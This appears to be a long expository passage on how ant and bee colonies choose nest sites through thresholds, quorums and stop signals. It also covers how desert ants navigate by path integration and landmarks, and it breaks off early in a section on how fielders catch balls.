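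A scout ant that accepts a site goes home and leads one nestmate to it, a slow procedure called tandem running. The follower can then inspect the site and start recruiting others. Once the number of ants at the site reaches a quorum, scouts stop leading nestmates and start carrying them, along with the queen and the brood. Carrying is much faster, but it moves ants that have not judged the site themselves.

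When researchers offered a colony only one new nest, scouts took longer to start recruiting if the nest was poor. For years this delay was a leading explanation of how colonies choose. Each recruit can bring others, so a small head start could grow until the better site reached its quorum first.

### Measuring a floor by crossing a trail

A new nest has to be large enough for the colony, and each scout judges the size individually. Mallon and Franks (2000), in *Ants estimate area using Buffon's needle*, offered colonies nests of different sizes. Only one of 16 colonies chose a nest half the standard size, and none of 15 chose one five-eighths the standard size.

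On her first visit, a scout walks an irregular path and lays a scent trail that only she responds to. She leaves, comes back and walks a different irregular path, which crosses the first one many times. If the first path has length *L*, the second has length *S* and the floor has area *A*, the expected number of crossings is

*N = 2SL / (πA)*.

The formula comes from a branch of geometry that began with the Comte de Buffon, who calculated in the 18th century how often a needle dropped on a lined surface will cross a line. A scout lays about 700 millimeters of trail and later walks about 500 millimeters. The formula predicts that she will cross her trail about 280 times on a floor of 800 square millimeters and about 560 times on a floor half as large. Hutchinson and Gigerenzer report that scouts crossed their trails 1.96 times as often in a nest of half the area.

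An ant does not have to calculate anything to judge a nest's size. First and second visits both most often last about 200 seconds, so the trail lengths *L* and *S* vary little. In a standard nest, a scout on her second visit crosses her first trail at a steady rate of about 1.2 times per second. If she rejected any nest where crossings came too quickly, she would reject small nests, and the rule would work in the dark and in a cavity of almost any shape. It would mislead her if she concentrated her trail in one part of the floor, but the scouts whose paths Mallon and Franks traced crossed their trails about equally often near the walls and in the middle.

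Two simpler rules failed to explain the colonies' choices. Scouts spend much of their time near the walls, so they might measure the perimeter, but 10 of 13 colonies preferred a standard nest to a half-size one with equally long walls. Scouts might instead use the average distance they walk before bumping into a wall. A barrier down the middle of a standard nest shortens that distance without changing the area much, yet 9 of 15 colonies chose the nest with the barrier.

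In the most direct test, the researchers covered the floor of a half-size nest with an acetate sheet that had holes over half its area. After 15 minutes they removed the sheet and, with it, about half of the scouts' trails. Eight of 20 colonies then chose the half-size nest over a standard one. The researchers took this roughly even split as strong evidence for the crossing rule, because halving the crossings should make a half-size nest seem full-size. An even split among so few colonies is weak evidence by itself. The contrast with the earlier result, in which one colony in 16 chose a half-size nest, is more convincing and shows that the ants' estimate depends on something they leave on the floor. Six of nine scouts also slowed down when they crossed their own earlier paths, which suggests that they notice the crossings.

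### Choosing without comparing nests

Robinson, Franks and colleagues (2011), in *A Simple Threshold Rule Is Sufficient to Explain Sophisticated Collective Decision-Making*, proposed that each ant has a fixed standard, accepts any nest that seems to exceed it, and otherwise forgets the nest and keeps searching. A colony could also pick the better of two nests if scouts visited both and recruited only to the one they preferred, but that mechanism is more complex.

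In simulations, ants differed in their standards and made errors in judging nests. On average, they accepted a good nest on 76 percent of visits and a poor one on 24 percent. When only one nest is available, an ant with these chances of accepting needs an average of about four visits to accept a poor nest and 1.3 to accept a good one. Scouts therefore appear to hesitate over the poor nest, though no ant is timing a delay. When both nests are available, most ants that reject the poor one soon find the good one and recruit to it. The few that recruit to the poor nest tend to have accepted it early, so the difference in delay disappears.

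In experiments, too, recruitment delays differed with nest quality when colonies had one new nest to consider, but not when they had a choice. The threshold rule also explains some behavior that had looked like ants comparing nests. In an earlier experiment, 92 percent of the ants that switched between a good and a poor nest recruited to the good one. Among simulated ants that switched, the figure was 98 percent, though they had no memory of other nests.

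Evidence on distance also counts against the idea that delays decide the outcome. Robinson, Smith and colleagues (2009) found in *Do ants make direct comparisons?* that colonies chose the better nest even when it was nine times farther away than the alternative. The longer trip should have canceled any head start the better nest gained from a shorter delay.

To test directly whether ants compare nests, the 2011 study fitted 752 ants in six colonies with radio tags and gave each colony one good nest and two poor ones. An ant that compares nests should tend to return to the good one after visiting it and then a poor one. Only 20 ants met the conditions for this test, of which 11 returned to the good nest and 9 went on to the second poor one. The sample rules out a strong preference but not a mild one. If ants really returned to the good nest three times in four, 11 or fewer of the 20 would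 do so about 4 percent of the time, but if they returned two times in three, the chance would be about 19 percent.

Among the ants that recruited nestmates, the eight that had found the good nest first typically visited no other nest before recruiting, while the five that had found a poor nest first typically visited two. If ants always sampled several nests before choosing, the first group would have visited more.

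The nests an ant has already visited may raise or lower its standard. The data do not rule this out, and when the researchers simulated it, they got almost the same results. Some evidence suggests that standards do shift. Anna Dornhaus and her colleagues found that colonies in undamaged nests keep surveying and move if they find a site sufficiently better than their own. They concluded that scouts must compare the empty nest with their home. A standard that depends on the quality of the home would produce the same moves without the ant having to remember any of the other nests on offer.

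### The quorum, and speed against accuracy

The quorum makes a group more reliable than its members. Suppose 15 scouts, each with the average chances of accepting a good or poor nest from the simulations, judge a nest once and independently, and the colony moves in if at least eight accept it. The colony will accept the good nest 98.7 percent of the time and the poor one 1.3 percent. A single ant can't reduce both kinds of error by changing her standard, because a stricter standard makes her reject more good nests as well as more poor ones. Bose et al. (2017) describe this advantage of quorums in a review of collective decisions. A closely related result by the Marquis de Condorcet is that if jurors judge independently and each is right more often than not, the majority is more reliable than any one of them. List et al. (2009) use this result in their study of honeybee swarms.

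A smaller quorum is quicker to reach but allows more mistakes. With a quorum of four instead of eight, the same 15 scouts would accept the poor nest about half the time. *Speed versus accuracy in decision-making ants* (Franks, Dechaume-Moncharmont and colleagues, 2008) treats the quorum as a key part of how rock ants make this trade-off. In experiments Franks's group published in 2003, colonies in harsh conditions, such as wind, used smaller quorums and chose faster but less accurately. If a day in the open is dangerous enough, settling quickly for a mediocre nest can be better than waiting for a good one, so colonies that make more mistakes aren't necessarily choosing badly.

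In the model in *Noise, cost and speed-accuracy trade-offs* (Marshall, Dornhaus and colleagues, 2005), letting scouts change their minds more readily could not raise accuracy without slowing the decision. Real colonies can still correct some errors. Franks, Hooper and colleagues showed in *Moving targets* (2007) that ants can sometimes change their destination after a move has begun.

### Honeybee dances and stop signals

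When a honeybee colony divides, a swarm of around 10,000 bees leaves the hive and hangs in a cluster, often on a branch, while scouts look for a cavity to nest in. Seeley, Visscher and Passino describe in *Group Decision Making in Honey Bee Swarms* how the zoologist Martin Lindauer noticed bees performing waggle dances on a swarm. In a hive, this dance tells other bees the direction and distance of food. But the dancers on the swarm carried no nectar or pollen, and they turned out to be scouts reporting possible nest sites.

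Rock ants either recruit to a site or don't, whereas bees adjust how much they recruit. The first bee to find a site usually dances for it even if it is poor, but bees returning from better sites perform more circuits of the dance. A scout dances less after each return visit to her site, until she stops.

This decline exaggerates differences in quality between sites. Suppose a bee performs 100 circuits after her first visit to a good site and 15 fewer after each later visit, for a total of 385. A bee that starts at 40 circuits for a poorer site and declines at the same rate will perform only 75. The better site gets 2.5 times as many circuits at first and about five times as many in total, though neither bee has compared the two sites. The decline also means that a site keeps its support only if newly recruited bees inspect it and dance for it themselves.

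The swarm prepares to fly when enough scouts have gathered at one site, even if some bees are still dancing for other sites. In 2004 Seeley and Visscher tested this by placing five good nest boxes side by side, which spread the scouts among them. Bees danced for the location as usual, but the swarm took longer to prepare for takeoff.

Scouts also act against rival sites. A scout may butt her head against a dancer while giving a short buzz, known as a stop signal, which makes the dancer more likely to quit. Seeley's group reported in 2012 that scouts direct these signals mainly at bees dancing for a different site. Pais, Hogan and colleagues (2013), in *A Mechanism for Value-Sensitive Decision-Making*, analyzed a model based on that work. Let *A* and *B* be the shares of scouts committed to two sites, and *U* the share still uncommitted. Then

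*dA/dt = γ_A U + ρ_A AU − α_A A − σ_B AB*

*dB/dt = γ_B U + ρ_B BU − α_B B − σ_A AB*.

The terms in each equation stand for discovery by uncommitted scouts, recruitment by dancing, spontaneous abandonment and stop signals from the rival camp. A scout that receives a stop signal becomes uncommitted. The colony chooses a site when that site's camp reaches the quorum. The researchers set the discovery and recruitment rates equal to a site's value, *v*, and the abandonment rate to 1/*v*. They gave both camps the same stop-signal strength, *σ*.

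When the sites are equally good, subtracting the second equation from the first gives

*d(A − B)/dt = (vU − 1/v)(A − B)*.

The stop-signal terms cancel because they remove scouts from both camps at the same rate, but stop signals still affect the outcome by increasing *U*. If *U* is above 1/*v*², any small lead grows and the swarm ends up choosing one site at random. If *U* is below 1/*v*², the lead shrinks and the swarm stays deadlocked. Without stop signals, *U* always settles below 1/*v*², so two equally good sites would keep equal support indefinitely.

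The signal strength needed to break a tie is

*σ\* = 4v³ / (v² − 1)²*,

which falls as the sites get better. Two sites of value 2 need a strength of about 3.6, while two of value 3 need only 1.7. At a strength of 2.5, then, the sites of value 2 would each hold 39 percent of the scouts, and if the quorum is higher than that the swarm would keep waiting. The two better sites would soon produce a winner.

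This looks like a sensible policy. Waiting is worthwhile when both options are poor, since a better one may turn up, but it gains little when both are good. Pais and colleagues point to evidence that swarms can choose one good site over four mediocre ones, which seems to require some way of not settling too soon. They also suggest that a swarm running out of honey could force a decision by gradually strengthening its stop signals. This is possible in the model, but they did not observe it in bees. With stronger signals, sites also have to differ more in value for the swarm to tell them apart reliably.

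### Colonies and the sequential probability ratio test

The sequential probability ratio test is a rule for deciding when to stop gathering evidence and choose between two hypotheses. Each observation adds to a running score the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under one hypothesis to its probability under the other. Sampling stops when the score reaches an upper or lower threshold. No other procedure with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average.

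If each inspection correctly indicates the better of two sites 60 percent of the time, the test amounts to waiting until one site leads by a fixed number of favorable reports. Waiting for a lead of four picks the better site about 84 percent of the time and takes an average of 13 reports. Waiting for a lead of eight raises the accuracy to 96 percent and the average to 37 reports. Taking a fixed number of reports and going with the majority would require about 75 reports to reach 96 percent.

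In models of the primate brain, two populations of neurons collect evidence for two options, and the first to reach its threshold determines the choice. Each population loses activity over time and inhibits the other. The models match the test when the inhibition is as strong as the loss. If inhibition is weaker, old evidence fades, and if it is stronger, early evidence counts too much.

James Marshall and colleagues applied the same analysis to ants and bees in *On optimal decision-making in brains and social insect colonies* (2009). They concluded that a colony could also reach the optimum if the groups of scouts backing each site competed directly. In later work with Hogan, they identified direct switching as crucial, meaning that a scout goes from supporting one site to supporting the other without first becoming neutral.

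A simplified colony shows why. Suppose every scout already supports a site. When scouts from opposing camps meet, those for A convert those for B at rate *a*, and those for B convert those for A at rate *b*. Then

*dA/dt = (a − b)AB* and *dB/dt = −(a − b)AB*.

Since *A + B* = 1, it follows that

*d ln(A/B)/dt = a − b*.

The logarithm of the ratio of the camps' sizes adds up the difference between the two conversion rates, *a − b*, over time. If that difference is proportional to the weight of the new evidence from the scouts' latest inspections, the logarithm is the score in the test. A quorum of 80 percent corresponds to a threshold of ln 4, or about 1.39. No scout needs to know the score or the size of either camp until the quorum is reached.

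To match the optimal test, scouts must not drop out of the contest, there must be enough of them for chance encounters to average out, and conversion rates must track the evidence in the right proportion. Real swarms probably don't meet these conditions. Stop signals, the mechanism that best fits the observed behavior, make bees neutral instead of converting them. Pais and colleagues found that their model traded speed for accuracy in a qualitatively similar way to the optimal test but did not reach the optimum with the rates they considered.

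It is also unclear that a swarm should use this test. The test minimizes the average time needed to reach a given error rate, and it takes longest when the options are equally good. In the example, if the sites were identical, reaching a lead of eight would take 64 reports on average instead of 37, even though the choice would not matter. A swarm trying to find a good home quickly should respond to how good the sites are as well as to which is better, as it does in the stop-signal model.

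### Colonies compared with lone ants

In 2011 Takao Sasaki and Stephen Pratt compared how colonies and lone ants of *Temnothorax rugatulus*, a North American relative of the rock ant, choose a nest. Both chose between two nests, each better than the other in one respect. A consistent chooser's preference between the two should not change when an inferior third nest is added. Adding such a decoy changed the preferences of lone ants but not those of colonies.

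The colony's advantage seems to come from dividing the work. A lone ant has to visit several nests, and her impression of one can affect her judgment of another. In a colony, most scouts visit few nests, so the decoy is unlikely to affect their judgment of the others. Colonies also cope with many options better than lone ants do.

Sasaki, Pratt and Kacelnik (2018), in *Parallel vs. comparative evaluation of alternative options by colonies and individuals*, timed the nest choices of lone ants and colonies to examine how they decide. A chooser that compares two options directly should take longer to choose between them than to accept one alone. A chooser that evaluates them in parallel and acts as soon as either is good enough should decide faster when there are two. Lone ants fitted the first pattern and colonies the second. So ants of this species can compare nests, but their colonies can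 choose well without relying on such comparisons.

Consistency is only part of making good decisions, since a colony that always chose the worse nest would be perfectly consistent.

### When recruitment locks in a poor choice

Recruitment that feeds on itself can also preserve a mistake. Many ants mark the route to food with scent, and nestmates that follow the trail to the food add to it on the way back. Modelers often assume that an ant at a fork chooses a branch with probability proportional to *(k + m)²*, where *m* is the number of scent marks on it and *k* determines how easily weak trails influence the choice. Suppose *k* is 20 and the branch to a poor food source has 100 marks when a richer source appears on an unmarked branch. An ant will take the old branch with probability

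*120² / (120² + 20²) = 0.97*.

Even if ants returning from the richer source each leave twice as many marks, the old trail will gain about 18 times as many marks as the new one. The colony will keep going to the poorer source, although every ant that finds the richer one responds to it correctly.

Laboratory ant colonies often keep using a food source after a better one appears. Grüter, Schürch and colleagues, in *Negative feedback enables fast and flexible collective decision-making in ants*, showed that crowding can help them switch. When the feeding sites could become crowded, colonies of the black garden ant, *Lasius niger*, moved most of their foragers to a better source that appeared later. In their simulations, this did not require the old trail to evaporate. Laboratory feeders with plenty of room may therefore make ants seem less flexible than they are in the wild.

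*Optimality of collective choices*, a modeling study of trail-laying ants, found that a colony is best at picking the richer of two food sources when its ants lay a certain amount of scent, and that many ants laying a little do better than a few laying a lot. *Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback* adds that the best strength of feedback depends on the number of options. A colony whose ants reinforce trails at a fixed rate may therefore choose well between two sources and badly among five, and its preferences can change when a new option appears. Even a colony that resists decoys when choosing a nest can have this problem with trails, because trail followers respond to how many ants went before them, while nest scouts mostly inspect a site themselves before recruiting to it.

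## How desert ants and other insects find their way

The desert ant *Cataglyphis fortis*, which lives on the salt pans of North Africa, has no scent trail to follow home, because heat evaporates scent and wind keeps shifting the sand. Each forager searches alone for insects that have died in the heat, sometimes more than 100 meters from the nest. Her path out winds, but once she finds food she walks almost straight back to the nest entrance, an inconspicuous hole in the ground. To do this, her brain, which weighs about a tenth of a milligram, must track direction and distance and combine the two.

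### A fixed template for a changing sky

In 1987 the Zurich zoologist Rüdiger Wehner applied the engineering term *matched filter* to the senses. He meant a sense organ or neural circuit whose layout fits the regularity a task depends on, so little computation remains. *Matched filtering and the ecology of vision in insects* quotes his view that these filters "severely limit the amount of information the brain can pick up" but spare it more intricate calculations.

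Insects such as ants and bees use polarized light in the sky as a compass. Sunlight scattered by the air becomes polarized, meaning that its electric field vibrates mainly in one direction. That direction varies across the sky in a pattern centered on the sun. The insects detect this pattern with a specialized strip at the upper rim of each eye, which sends signals through its own neural pathway.

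According to Wehner, Michel and Antonsen (1996), in *Visual navigation in insects*, ants and bees use one simplified template of the sky's polarization pattern at all times of day. The actual pattern changes as the sun climbs, so an exact navigator could find the sun's direction from any patch of blue sky only by changing its calculation through the day. The insects probably read the pattern by turning. The combined response of their detectors is strongest when they face directly toward or away from the sun's side of the sky, and that direction can serve as the zero point of the compass.

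A fixed template of the sky's polarization pattern must be wrong for most of the day, because the pattern changes as the sun climbs. At sunrise, vertically polarized light lies 90 degrees to either side of the sun at every height above the horizon. When the sun is 25 degrees up, simple scattering theory predicts that vertically polarized light 60 degrees above the horizon lies only 74 degrees to either side of the sun. An insect with the sunrise pattern as its template that could see only that patch would misjudge its direction by 16 degrees.

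Real insects make these errors when researchers train them under the whole sky and then test them with a single patch. Wehner's group used the errors to reconstruct the template. The errors disappear if the insect sees the same part of the sky in training and in the test, because it makes the same mistake both times. On a short foraging trip, the compass therefore only has to be consistent between the way out and the way back. On longer trips the sun moves, and insects correct for this with an internal clock and another simplified rule.

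### Adding up the outbound journey

With a compass and a measure of distance, an ant can navigate by path integration, keeping a running estimate of the direction and distance home based on its own movements. Ronacher (2008), in *Path integration as the basic navigation mechanism of the desert ant Cataglyphis*, describes the classic evidence. Researchers catch an ant at a food source and release it some distance away. The ant walks in the direction that would have been right from the food source, and when it reaches the point where the nest should have been, it turns sharply and begins to search. If it had been retracing its steps, it would have been lost after the move, and if it had a map and recognized the place, it would have headed for the real nest.

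The exact way to keep such an estimate is vector addition. Write *x* and *y* for the ant's position east and north of the nest, and *λ* for the direction it is walking, measured from east. Each short step of length *Δs* changes the position by

*Δx = Δs cos λ* and *Δy = Δs sin λ*.

The ant doesn't need to remember its route, because the two totals are enough at every moment. The same information can take the form of a distance *r* from the nest and a bearing *φ*. If *δ = λ − φ* is the angle between the ant's walking direction and its bearing from the nest, the exact updates are

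*Δr = Δs cos δ* and *Δφ = 57.3 (Δs/r) sin δ*,

with angles in degrees.

Müller and Wehner (1988), in *Path integration in desert ants, Cataglyphis fortis*, concluded that ants use something cruder. They made ants walk to food through channels with two straight legs, open to the sky but with no view of landmarks, and then released them on open ground. The ants headed home in the wrong direction on average, by an amount that depended on the angle between the legs and on their relative lengths. A rule without any trigonometry described these errors well. As Vickerstaff and Cheung (2012), in *Which coordinate system for modelling path integration?*, explain, the rule amounts to the exact updates with straight lines in place of the cosine, a polynomial in place of the sine, and a scaling factor. In its usual form it is

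*Δr = Δs (1 − |δ|/90)* and *Δφ = 0.00004 (Δs/r) δ (180 − δ)(180 + δ)*.

The first formula agrees with the cosine at 0, 90 and 180 degrees. The second agrees with the sine where the sine is zero but is too large in between, by about 53 percent when *δ* is 90 degrees.

Suppose an ant walks 10 meters east and then 5 meters north. It is now 11.2 meters from the nest, and home lies 26.6 degrees south of west. Under the approximate rule, the first leg causes no error because *δ* is zero throughout. At the corner *δ* jumps to 90 degrees, and the estimated bearing starts to turn by 8.7 degrees per meter instead of the correct 5.7. Both rates fall as the leg goes on. If the ant updates its estimate in very short steps, it ends with an estimated bearing of about 37 degrees and an estimated distance of 11.1 meters. It therefore heads home about 10 degrees off course, crosses its outbound path 3.3 meters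 short of the nest, and stops about 2 meters from the entrance.

### Explaining the homing errors

Other mechanisms, such as a fading memory, can produce the same errors. If an ant adds vectors exactly but *x* and *y* both shrink at a constant rate while it walks, earlier parts of the journey count for less than recent ones, and its estimate is biased toward the direction of the last leg. Vickerstaff and Cheung fitted this leaky-memory model to the homing directions from the channel experiments, assuming a walking speed of 0.33 meters per second, and found a decay rate of 0.0185 per second.

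They also fitted it to a different error, ants' underestimation of long journeys. Sommer and Wehner (2003) had reported this error in *The ant's estimation of distance travelled*, after training ants to forage at different distances along straight channels. These data gave a decay rate of only 0.00171 per second. The table applies each method to the journey of 10 meters east and 5 meters north.

| Method | Heading home, degrees south of west | Distance walked before searching |
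|---|---|---|
| Exact vector addition | 26.6 | 11.2 m |
| Approximate rule of 1988 | 37 | 11.1 m |
| Leaky memory, fitted to two-leg journeys | 37 | 6.1 m |
| Leaky memory, fitted to long straight journeys | 27.5 | 10.4 m |

The 1988 rule and the faster leak give the same heading, so we can't determine from the ants' headings which mechanism they use. The distances they walk are more informative. With the faster leak, an ant that walked 10 meters in a straight line would start searching after 6.4 meters on the way back, but ants in such tests go about 10. The 1988 rule is exact on any straight journey, however long, so it can't explain why ants underestimate long ones. Neither mechanism accounts for both errors with a single setting. Vickerstaff and Cheung also showed that a leak produces identical errors whether the brain stores the vector as two coordinates or as a distance and an angle.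 They concluded that behavior alone is unlikely to reveal the computation, at least without an analysis of random errors.

Wehner and colleagues think the errors may be useful. An ant that turns too far crosses the first leg of its outbound journey, where it may come upon landmarks it already knows. They also point to a model neural network that could produce either exact or approximate path integration after small changes to its parameters, which suggests that ants are not limited to the approximation. This explanation is plausible, but it needs a test of whether ants with the error get home sooner than ants without it.

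The errors do little harm in ordinary foraging, because ants normally turn left and right in a way that makes the errors cancel. But they can still appear outside the channels. In an experiment in *Ant Navigation*, ants that had to walk around a barrier on their way home afterwards veered off the direct course in the direction the 1988 rule predicts.

### Measuring distance by stride

For decades biologists suspected that insects judge distance by the energy they use. Ants carrying loads of up to four times their own weight still judged distance correctly, which ruled out this explanation for ants. Ants with the lower parts of their eyes painted over also judged it rather well, so they didn't depend on watching the ground go by.

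In 2006 Matthias Wittlinger and colleagues tested whether ants measure distance by their strides. They let ants walk 10 meters to a feeder, then glued stilts to the legs of some and shortened the legs of others before the journey home. Ants on stilts walked about 15 meters before searching for the nest, and ants with shortened legs stopped well short of 10. The ants would do this if they took as many strides home as they had taken out. On their next trip from the nest, the ants on stilts used their altered legs in both directions and searched for the nest at the correct distance, 10 meters.

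Counting strides alone would overestimate distances across hilly ground, since a path over a hill is longer than the horizontal distance it covers. Ronacher reports that ants still navigate precisely after climbing hills and walls, which indicates that they measure the slope and allow for it.

Flying honeybees judge distance mostly by optic flow, the movement of the scene across the eye. Harald Esch and John Burns trained bees to visit a feeder 70 meters from the hive, then raised it on a balloon to a height of 90 meters. The straight-line distance grew to 114 meters, but the bees' dances indicated about 25 meters, because the ground moves past the eye more slowly from higher up. In another experiment, bees flew 6 meters through a narrow patterned tunnel, where the nearby walls moved past the eye faster, and danced as though they had flown about 180 meters. Optic flow works as a measure of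 distance when bees fly at their usual height over ordinary ground.

### Searching for a missed nest

Even an ant with a good estimate of its nest's position will often miss the nest. After a journey of 100 meters, an error of 5 degrees puts the ant about 9 meters to one side. Desert ants then walk in loops that grow wider and return now and then to the place where they expect the nest, so they search most thoroughly where the nest is most likely to be. Vickerstaff and Cheung note that a steadily widening spiral would be the most efficient search, but an ant that passed the entrance without noticing it would never come back to it. The 2018 study *A simple mathematical model using centred loops and random perturbations accurately reconstructs search patterns observed in desert ants* reproduced the ants' paths with little more than these two components.

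*Uncertainty about nest position influences systematic search strategies in desert ants* (2006) reports that ants also searched more widely for the nest after longer foraging trips. This makes sense because path integration accumulates error as the ant walks. The ant doesn't need to estimate its own uncertainty, since a rule that widened its search loops after longer journeys would be enough.

Path integration can also send an ant away from a nest right in front of it. Voegeli, Sommer and colleagues (2024), in *Vector-based navigation in desert ants*, describe an experiment in which researchers carried ants from a feeder to their own nest entrance, where the odor was familiar and nestmates were running in and out. The ants hurried away and walked the full distance that would have taken them home from the feeder. The running estimate returns to zero only when an ant goes inside the nest.

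### Steering by views and smells

Ants use landmarks when there are any. Wehner and colleagues placed three black cylinders around a nest. They then took ants that had just got home, and so had no distance left to walk, to a distant place with the same three cylinders. The ants searched in the middle. When the cylinders stood twice as far apart, the ants no longer searched in the center, so they had not learned to look in "the middle of three cylinders". When the cylinders were also twice as tall and wide, so that they looked the same from the center as before, the ants searched around the center again, though less precisely.

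These results fit view matching, in which an insect stores a largely unprocessed image and moves so that its current view becomes more like that image. Ants may also use stored views as a compass. They could turn on the spot, compare what they see in each direction with a remembered view, and walk toward the best match. A distant skyline changes little over a few meters, so this can work in places the ant has never visited. In one test, ants released up to 30 meters away returned to the nest. Moving toward a better match would have been enough to get them there, even though they seemed to a human observer to know where they were.

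Path integration helps ants learn these views. Before they begin to forage, ants make short learning walks around the nest, using their running estimate of the home direction to know which way to look. *A Vector-Based Computational Model of Multimodal Insect Learning Walks* (2025) simulates these walks and calculates the home direction from a running sum of steps with small random errors.

When the home vector and the landmarks disagree, ants often take a course between the two. Voegeli and colleagues say that the known behavior of desert ants fits weighting each source by its reliability. Suppose the home vector has a typical error of 10 degrees and the landmarks a typical error of 20. The best weights are inversely proportional to the squared errors, or 4 to 1 in favor of the home vector. If the two sources point 40 degrees apart, the ant should head 8 degrees from the home vector's direction.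 The combined error would be about 9 degrees, slightly less than with the home vector alone. A circuit could approximate this average if each source influenced steering more strongly the more reliable it was, as a stored view does when it matches the scene more sharply.

The wind breaks a female moth's scent into separate wisps, so a male following it can tell little from the concentration at any moment about the distance or direction of the source. He flies upwind when he meets scent. When he loses it, he stops advancing and flies from side to side across the wind until he meets some again. This works because the source is upwind, and flying crosswind is a good way to find a narrow plume again after drifting out of it. In 2007 Massimo Vergassola and colleagues simulated a searcher that calculated which move was expected to provide the most information about the source's location. It also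 zigzagged and moved back and forth across the wind, so the moth's simple rule produces much the same movements as a demanding calculation.

Desert ants finish the journey home by scent, following a plume of carbon dioxide to the nest entrance. Other colonies' nests also give off carbon dioxide, and their residents attack strangers. According to *Context-dependent influence of path integration on nest plume following in desert ants* (2026), homing ants must avoid following plumes from foreign nests. The home vector could help, since a plume that an ant meets far from where its nest should be is probably another colony's.

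### Vector memory in the central complex

The 1988 rule seemed attractive partly because it avoids sines and cosines, which are laborious to calculate by hand but may not be hard for neurons to compute. The evidence for this comes from the central complex, a region in the middle of the insect brain where a ring-like network of cells tracks which way the insect is facing.

In 2017 Thomas Stone, Barbara Webb and colleagues used anatomy and recordings from the nocturnal bee *Megalopta* to build a circuit model of path integration. Its basic idea is that each memory cell has a fixed direction and adds up how far the insect has traveled that way. For a cell with direction *d*, each step changes the total by

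*Δs cos(λ − d)*.

The cosine needs no separate calculation if the activity of the compass cells already varies around the ring as a cosine wave. Cells that respond to speed supply *Δs*.

After the journey of 10 meters east and 5 meters north, the cell for east holds 10, the cell for northeast 10.6, the cell for north 5 and the cell for west −10, measured from a resting level. Apart from noise, the cells have added the two legs exactly, as vectors. Their values form a wave that peaks at the insect's bearing from home, 26.6 degrees north of east, and the wave's height is the distance, 11.2 meters. Other cells compare this wave with the current heading, and the insect turns toward home.

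In this format the exact method is also the simpler one. Vickerstaff and Cheung point out that the cells need only speed and heading to update their totals, whereas a system that stores a distance and an angle has to feed its current estimate back into each update. It also has to divide by the distance, which is impossible at the nest's expected position, where the distance is zero. The angle would also have to flip by half a turn whenever a searching ant walked over that position. For these reasons they judged fixed-direction systems the most robust.

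The number of cells in the insect brain may also suit path integration. In simulations for *A Neurocomputational Model of Goal-Directed Navigation in Insect-Inspired Artificial Agents* (2017), the error of path integration was much larger with 6 or 9 cells per layer than with 18, and adding more cells hardly reduced it. Part of the insect central complex has between 16 and 32 columns. The match is suggestive, but many other features of the brain could explain the number of columns, and the simulations tested only path integration.

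Insects can also store vectors. After a successful trip, an ant keeps the reverse of its home vector in long-term memory and can follow it back to the food days later. Voegeli and colleagues tested whether ants can combine two such memories. They trained 60 ants to visit feeder A, 4.5 meters from the nest, and feeder B, 5.7 meters away and 45 degrees to one side. Then they removed the food from A and opened a new channel that ran past both places. Forty of the 60 ants made their first turn back toward A on the side where B had been, and as a group they searched more and more around B's position. Of 17 ants that had visited only A, eight began on the left and nine on the right.

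Errors in the ants' sky compass made the test stricter. From inside a channel, ants see only a strip of sky, so they misjudge the channel's direction, and the error depends on the time of day. From earlier measurements, the researchers estimated that the 4.1 meters between the feeders would seem to the ants to be between 2.3 and 5.7 meters. The ants' searches peaked nearer to these distorted positions than to B's true position, as expected if they were relying on path integration. The experiment doesn't show that ants can choose the direction of a new shortcut in the open, because in the channel they could go only one way or the other.

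Two mechanisms could explain the result. An ant might subtract the vector for A from the vector for B to get the shortcut. Or it might recall the vector for B and walk until its running estimate of its position matched it, without working out a route between the feeders. Voegeli and colleagues prefer the second explanation, while Rickesh Patel and colleagues argued in a 2024 study that bumblebees do perform calculations on stored vectors. In either case, the ant has more than a single fixed rule, because it holds several destinations in memory. That is one ingredient of internal optimization, but the ant may not compare the consequences of going to each destination. In Voegeli and colleagues' account, each vector has a weight that could depend on food quality, distance and time since the last visit. The weight for A falls as the ant searches there without success, and the ant leaves for B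 when B's weight is larger.

### The dispute over cognitive maps

A cognitive map is an internal record of where places lie relative to one another, which an animal can use to plan a route between any two of them. Psychologists have often treated a novel shortcut as proof that an animal has such a map. The experiment with two feeders weakens that inference, because ants took something like a shortcut with no landmarks in view, and the vectors from a common origin to the two places were enough to produce it.

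The dispute over map use has been sharpest for honeybees. When researchers catch bees and release them elsewhere in familiar territory, the bees often set off in the direction they would have flown from the place of capture, then later turn and fly home. Randolf Menzel and colleagues interpreted this as map use. A rival explanation was that bees remember a home vector for each landmark and use the sun to find its direction.

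In 2014 James Cheeseman, Menzel and colleagues tested whether bees have a map by anesthetizing them, which shifts their internal clock and therefore their sun compass. The shift did not make the later homeward flight slower or less accurate, and they concluded that bees must have a map. Allen Cheung and 12 colleagues replied that the evidence was still unconvincing. The experiment is evidence against bees navigating by vectors tied to the sun, but a shifted clock also wouldn't affect a bee that steered by matching the skyline.

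Voegeli and colleagues describe a test that would separate these explanations better. Researchers would train insects to visit two feeders with distinctive surroundings, then carry them from the nest to one feeder before they had set out. An insect whose running estimate is still zero has no vector to follow, so it could fly or walk directly to the other feeder only if it could tell from the view where it was relative to other places. Nobody has yet done this under well-controlled conditions in ants or bees. Preliminary trials with *Cataglyphis fortis* gave negative results, and in familiar landscapes ants seem to use views to find the direction of a goal but not to work out their own position.

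## Catching and intercepting moving targets

A fielder in baseball or cricket has three or four seconds to reach the spot where a ball will come down. That spot depends on the ball's speed, launch angle and spin, and on the air it passes through, and a fielder can't judge any of these accurately. McLeod and Dienes (1996), in *Do Fielders Know Where to Go to Catch the Ball*, consider three balls launched at 45 degrees toward a fielder 45 meters away, at about 22, 24 and 26 meters per second. The slowest lands 5 meters in front of him, the next reaches his hands and the fastest lands 5 meters behind him. The three flights look nearly the same for the first 0.84 seconds, yet most competent fielders would already be running the right way by then.

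### Chapman's result

In 1968 the physicist Seville Chapman analyzed what a fielder sees as a ball approaches. Ignore air resistance, and suppose that the ball travels at horizontal speed *v* and stays in the air for *T* seconds. Its height after *t* seconds is

*y = (g/2) t (T − t)*,

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 meters per second squared. If the fielder is standing at the landing point, the ball's horizontal distance from him is *x = v(T − t)*. Call the angle of his gaze above the horizontal *α*. Its tangent is

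*tan α = y/x = gt / (2v)*.

The factor *T − t* cancels, so the tangent grows at the constant rate *g/(2v)*. For a ball with a horizontal speed of 20 meters per second, that is 0.245 per second.

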